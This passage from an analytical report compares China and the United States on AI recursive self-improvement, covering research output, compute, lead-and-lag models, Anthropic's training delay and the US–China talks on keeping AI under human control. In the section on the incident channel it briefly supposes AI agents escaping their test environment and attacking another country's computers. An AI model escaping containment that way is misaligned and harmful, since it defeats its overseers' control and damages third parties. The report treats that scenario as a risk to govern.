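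This is a good argument that China can stay close, but a weaker one that it leads. Catching up requires someone else to be ahead, and when the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead a new approach by 2027, Yao named OpenAI. He also listed what China still needed: a way past the bottlenecks in chips and chipmaking equipment, business customers more willing to pay, and more people prepared to bet on unproven ideas. The bottlenecks in chips and equipment matter most for self-improvement. A team can copy a published loop in a few weeks, but running it several times on a model the size of Hy4 takes chips that American companies can buy more easily.

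### Scores for the two countries

The ratings in this table are judgments from the evidence so far, on a scale of weak, moderate and strong. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence for a rating.

| Measure | China | United States | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Strong. Level or ahead in AI generally, depending on the counting rule | Strong. Slightly ahead among the most-cited papers | A count of self-improvement papers by country, and of how many test the recursion |
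| Open methods | Strong. Detailed papers and open-weight models from companies and universities | Moderate. AlphaEvolve and Hyperagents are public, but companies withhold much of their best work | Whether Chinese companies became less open in 2026 |
| Internal automation | Unknown. Tencent and Zhipu describe examples but give no company-wide figure | Strong. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures, and METR has examined Anthropic from inside | A shared measure that outsiders can check |
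| Computing power | Moderate. Export controls limit access to the best chips, and software for Huawei's is still developing | Strong. About five times China's capacity in a partial 2025 dataset | A current estimate of each country's capacity, and of the share that goes to self-improvement |
| Staff | Strong. A large supply of graduates, more of whom now stay | Strong. Keeps most of the Chinese researchers it already has | The number of self-improvement researchers in each country, and moves between them in 2026 |

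## What the comparison says about competition

### The first-mover argument

Even a small advantage today would matter enormously if the first company or country to achieve recursive self-improvement (RSI) gained a lead that nobody could close. Chow describes this assumption as the usual logic of the race, and Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that it shapes how AI companies in San Francisco and policymakers in Washington talk about China. If automated research alone decides who leads, China's strengths in robots, cheap open models and everyday uses of AI hardly matter.

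Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Anthropic makes a more limited claim in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, which is that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they enforce export controls better and stop "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies.

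The lead will last only if three conditions hold. First, passing some threshold has to make research permanently faster, not just produce one jump. Second, a follower that reaches the same threshold has to gain less from it or arrive too late for it to matter. Third, the follower must not get the leader's methods and models. There is little public evidence for the first condition. Only four of the 26 papers that claim a better improver tested that claim fairly, and the gains in R-Zero and RSI-Anything declined after the first round.

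### Two laboratories and a threshold

Suppose two laboratories each advance one unit a month, and the second is six months behind the first. Each triples its speed when it passes a certain threshold. The table shows how many units each laboratory is from the threshold, by months since the leader passed it.

| Case | Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader passes the threshold | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 units | 6 months |
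| Follower passes it and also triples its speed | 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 units | 6 months |
| One year later | 18 | 54 | 36 | 18 units | 6 months |
| One year later, if the follower only doubled its speed | 18 | 54 | 24 | 30 units | 10 months |
| Published methods bring the follower to the threshold two months sooner | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 units | 4 months |

By the time the follower passes the threshold, the leader has spent six months moving at three units a month, so the gap has grown from 6 units to 18. But the follower is still six months behind. After that, both move at the same speed, so the gap and the lag stay constant.

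Whether the lag or the gap matters more depends on what the lead is for. The lag matters more to a government that wants to repair its software before a rival has an equally good hacking model. The gap matters more when one side's model is attacking a network and the other's is defending it. The first-mover argument is right that the gap can grow quickly, but in this case it stops growing once the follower catches up with the method.

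The lead keeps growing only if the follower speeds up less than the leader after passing the threshold. If the follower can only double its speed, perhaps because it has fewer chips, the leader gains another unit every month. The leader would also have pulled away if both had passed the threshold on the same day, so in this case the permanent advantage comes from having more chips, and arriving first only adds to it.

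Assuming a single threshold may understate the leader's advantage, because self-improvement could speed up research repeatedly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, analyses the most explosive possibilities and finds that much depends on the generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. If each round doubles a system's capability and takes half as long as the one before, starting at four months, any number of rounds fits into eight months and capability grows without limit. At that point, a rival that started six months later would be only halfway through its first round.

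If no round can take less than a month, this never happens. Both laboratories end up doubling their capability every month, with the leader 64 times as capable as the follower but still only six months ahead. The Forethought paper concludes that growth towards infinity requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero, which makes it harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Under that kind of growth, the leader's advantage would keep increasing even if the lag stayed the same.

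The loops that laboratories have described have generation times far above zero. AIDE² tested a new version of its agent about every two hours, but it did not change the underlying model. One turn of AlphaEvolve's loop takes months, and loops that design chips take even longer. A laboratory could shorten some of the steps in these loops, but nobody has shown how to remove them.

The current lag is also short. Epoch AI's average for it was seven months at the start of 2026, and Brookings, a research institute in Washington, puts it at "several months or more". If the lag in the example were 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes, the gap when the follower passed the threshold would be 36 to 72 units instead of 18. Policies that change the lag could therefore matter more than which laboratory passes the threshold first.

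### Does self-improvement need the physical world?

The example assumes that both laboratories are heading for the same threshold. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that many Chinese scientists have a different one in mind. American laboratories mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing code and running experiments on computers, while many prominent Chinese researchers think human-level AI also has to learn by acting in the physical world.

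Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, describes the process as a closed loop. A model first learns to understand language, images and its surroundings. It then gets "hands and feet", uses a world model to predict what its actions will do, and acts. The results become a training signal that changes the model. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues for this approach on the grounds that a fixed dataset, however large, contains only what people have already expressed, so a system that learns from nothing else will eventually run out of new things to learn.

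Scientists outside the companies hold similar views. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began working on learning robots in the 1980s, expects AI to progress from talking with people to acting in virtual worlds and finally to acting in the real one. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also sees physical interaction as the last stage. Local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks and collect data. But Qian finds that views within China differ. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, Zhipu treats coding agents as central, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao considers large models the foundation for everything else, including robots.

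Qian suspects that circumstances partly shaped these ideas. China has a shortage of advanced chips and a huge manufacturing industry, so a theory in which robots matter more than chips is convenient. The American theory is just as convenient for companies with plenty of chips and few factories. This is a reason to give less weight to how popular each theory is in its own country, though it doesn't make either theory wrong.

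If the physical view is right, a runaway lead becomes less likely. A robot needs several seconds to pick up a box however clever its software is, and a broken arm has to be repaired, so physical trials limit how short each generation can be. The best way round that limit is to run thousands of robots at once, which would favour the country that can build them cheaply.

Qian also argues that Chinese laboratories do such work without announcing it. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute also said the system had found more than 100 new model architectures in two days, probably a reference to ASI-Arch. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code, about the share that Anthropic reported for May. Neither Chinese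 organization used the term RSI.

Qian does not accuse Chinese companies of hiding anything. Automating coding saves a company money whatever it believes about superintelligence, and a Chinese company has little reason to describe that work in the terms Californian labs use. Analysts who judge China's ambitions by searching speeches for "RSI" will therefore miss much of the relevant work.

Tencent, Zhipu's Tang Jie and the Chinese researchers behind the five-level scale now use the term. The researchers behind the scale also disagree with the physical view on the quickest route. The Rundown AI reports that they see coding as the clearest way to RSI, because tests give immediate feedback on software changes, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. Most American laboratories would agree about coding.

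Qian was right that Chinese laboratories were automating their own research, but the claim that they don't call it RSI is out of date. The physical view still has influential supporters, and projects such as the robot-training system RISE put it into practice. But quotations from eminent scientists are weak evidence of how companies use their computing power. Terminal-RSI, CUDA Agent and Frontis-MA1 all improve through software alone. Judging by these systems, the two countries are pursuing much the same thing.

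The Chinese government seems less committed to a race than the companies in either country. Its five-year plan of March 2026 includes exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, and Zheng Nanning, a professor who wants AI to act in and adapt to the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. But the plan's summary omits the goal, and most of the state's targets are for using AI in the economy. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". That could change quickly, but so far the race for RSI is mostly between companies.

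### Methods and models that cross the border

Research in one country regularly speeds up research in the other. ASI-Arch, a Chinese system, used OpenAI's models to search for new architectures. American researchers can read exactly how ByteDance trained CUDA Agent, and anyone can download Hy4.

American companies also build products on Chinese models. For example, Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese open-weight models, which a company can adapt to its own needs.

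Cursor is the most relevant example for self-improvement. Programmers use it to write software, including software for AI research, so a good Chinese model could make American researchers more productive. Universities and startups gain more from this than the largest American laboratories, which have stronger models of their own. Universities and startups need weights they can retrain, and they can't get them from Anthropic or OpenAI.

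To make the country less dependent on Chinese models, the US government could bar them from federal contract work and support American open models as an alternative. The ban would limit the government's own use of Chinese models, but private laboratories could still use published Chinese methods. Supporting American open models could also help Chinese companies catch up, because Chinese laboratories could download those models too.

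Openness can widen the leader's lead. In the example, suppose the follower publishes everything, the leader publishes nothing, and the follower's papers raise the leader's speed from 3 units a month to 3.5. The gap when the follower passes the threshold is then 21 units instead of 18. This may be happening now, since Chinese companies publish more of their methods and American companies have more chips to run them on. Nobody has measured how much either side gains.

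Chinese openness may not last either. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Xi Jinping praised openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, but called for early warning of risks and for AI to stay under human control. To make money, some Chinese developers have already stopped releasing their models' weights.

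ChinaTalk also asked its writers what would happen when a Chinese lab built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Three of the four rated a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, as the most likely outcome or tied for most likely. Their estimates of the chance that the state would keep the model largely to itself ranged from 10% to 45%. These are informed guesses, and the wide range shows that Chinese policy is hard to predict even for people who follow it closely.

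### Anthropic's training delay

A laboratory that believes the first-mover argument has a strong reason not to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if researchers spent it making the models safe.

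On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

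Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median forecast that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals may release a better model in the meantime. But Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, as does everyone else's, so the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

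Neither figure gives reason to think the delay will end the United States' lead over China. Three days is less than 2% of a seven-month lag. The commercial harm is almost entirely to Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google, so competition between American companies is probably a bigger obstacle to a delay like this than competition with China.

The delay might even protect the lead. Aschenbrenner thought weak security at American laboratories could help China catch up, since anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result without doing the research. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, and preventing it takes the full six weeks, leaving four and a half months. Even if only the lead matters, the delay is worth it if the chance of theft would otherwise have been more than one in four.

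The AI Futures Project expects waiting periods to have more effect. The group forecasts that applying Anthropic's 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates, with wide uncertainty, that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. It assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous to the proposal.

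A waiting period lengthens the generation time. A laboratory can still build a better model every few weeks, but it can't immediately use each one to develop the next. A waiting period therefore targets runaway growth more precisely than delaying a single training run does.

### How long a lead allows for caution

Competition with China is a more serious objection when the proposed slowdown is longer than the American lead. That lead is currently seven months, and even the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two" exceeds it. If a slowdown delayed the United States by a year and China kept its old pace, China would reach critical capabilities five months before the United States. China would probably slow down somewhat too, since its laboratories learn from American releases.

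Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes combining slower progress at home with strict export controls and talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has other ways to hold China back and that its lead is big enough for reasonable precautions. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would suit this plan well because it is about as long as the extra time Amodei wants.

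The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any likely lead. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing. So the disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. A national lead can provide most of the time needed if one or two years are enough, but a ten-year delay would require an agreement with China.

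Most precautions that companies and legislators discuss are much smaller than either plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt the American position. This seems right for measures like risk assessments and outside evaluators, but it wouldn't be true of a year-long pause.

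### What the two governments have said

China's government objects to others citing China as the reason to race in AI. The Rundown AI cites an Associated Press report from September 2026 in which foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun rejected AI warnings aimed at China and called for cooperation on global AI governance. In that reply, he did not say how much risk China would accept from recursive self-improvement.

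Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

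An incident channel could be useful for self-improving systems. If agents in one country escaped their test environment and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating the attack as a deliberate act of the state. But the channel only helps after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't limit what either side builds.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the official accounts differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's proposal, mentions no agreement on military AI, and attributes no remark about AI to Trump. Xinhua also published a longer English version that refers to "security risks" instead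 of "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings, so the difference may only reflect the translator's choice.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account to CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the leaders agreed that people must be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI must not launch major military action on its own. This is narrower than Xi's call for human control of all AI, but it is a firmer commitment if China sees it the same way. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

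BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either account, saying the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase appears neither in Xinhua's report of Xi's words nor in Bessent's reported remarks, so it may not be the text of an agreement. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gives a very different impression of the same day.

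The two countries were still competing when their leaders met. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

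Neither account mentions RSI or limits on using AI to build AI. A rule that a person must approve a missile launch would not affect a laboratory whose agents rewrite their own training code overnight. Xi's principle of human control could in theory cover that laboratory, but only if the two countries agreed on what counts as control and found a way to check it.

An agreement on RSI would be hard to check. A missile test is visible from space, but an improvement loop looks like any other work in a data centre. ChinaTalk says nobody has a confident estimate of how much AI computing power China has, because satellite images of a building don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Checking would probably require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres, which neither government has publicly offered. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in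 Miami in mid-December.
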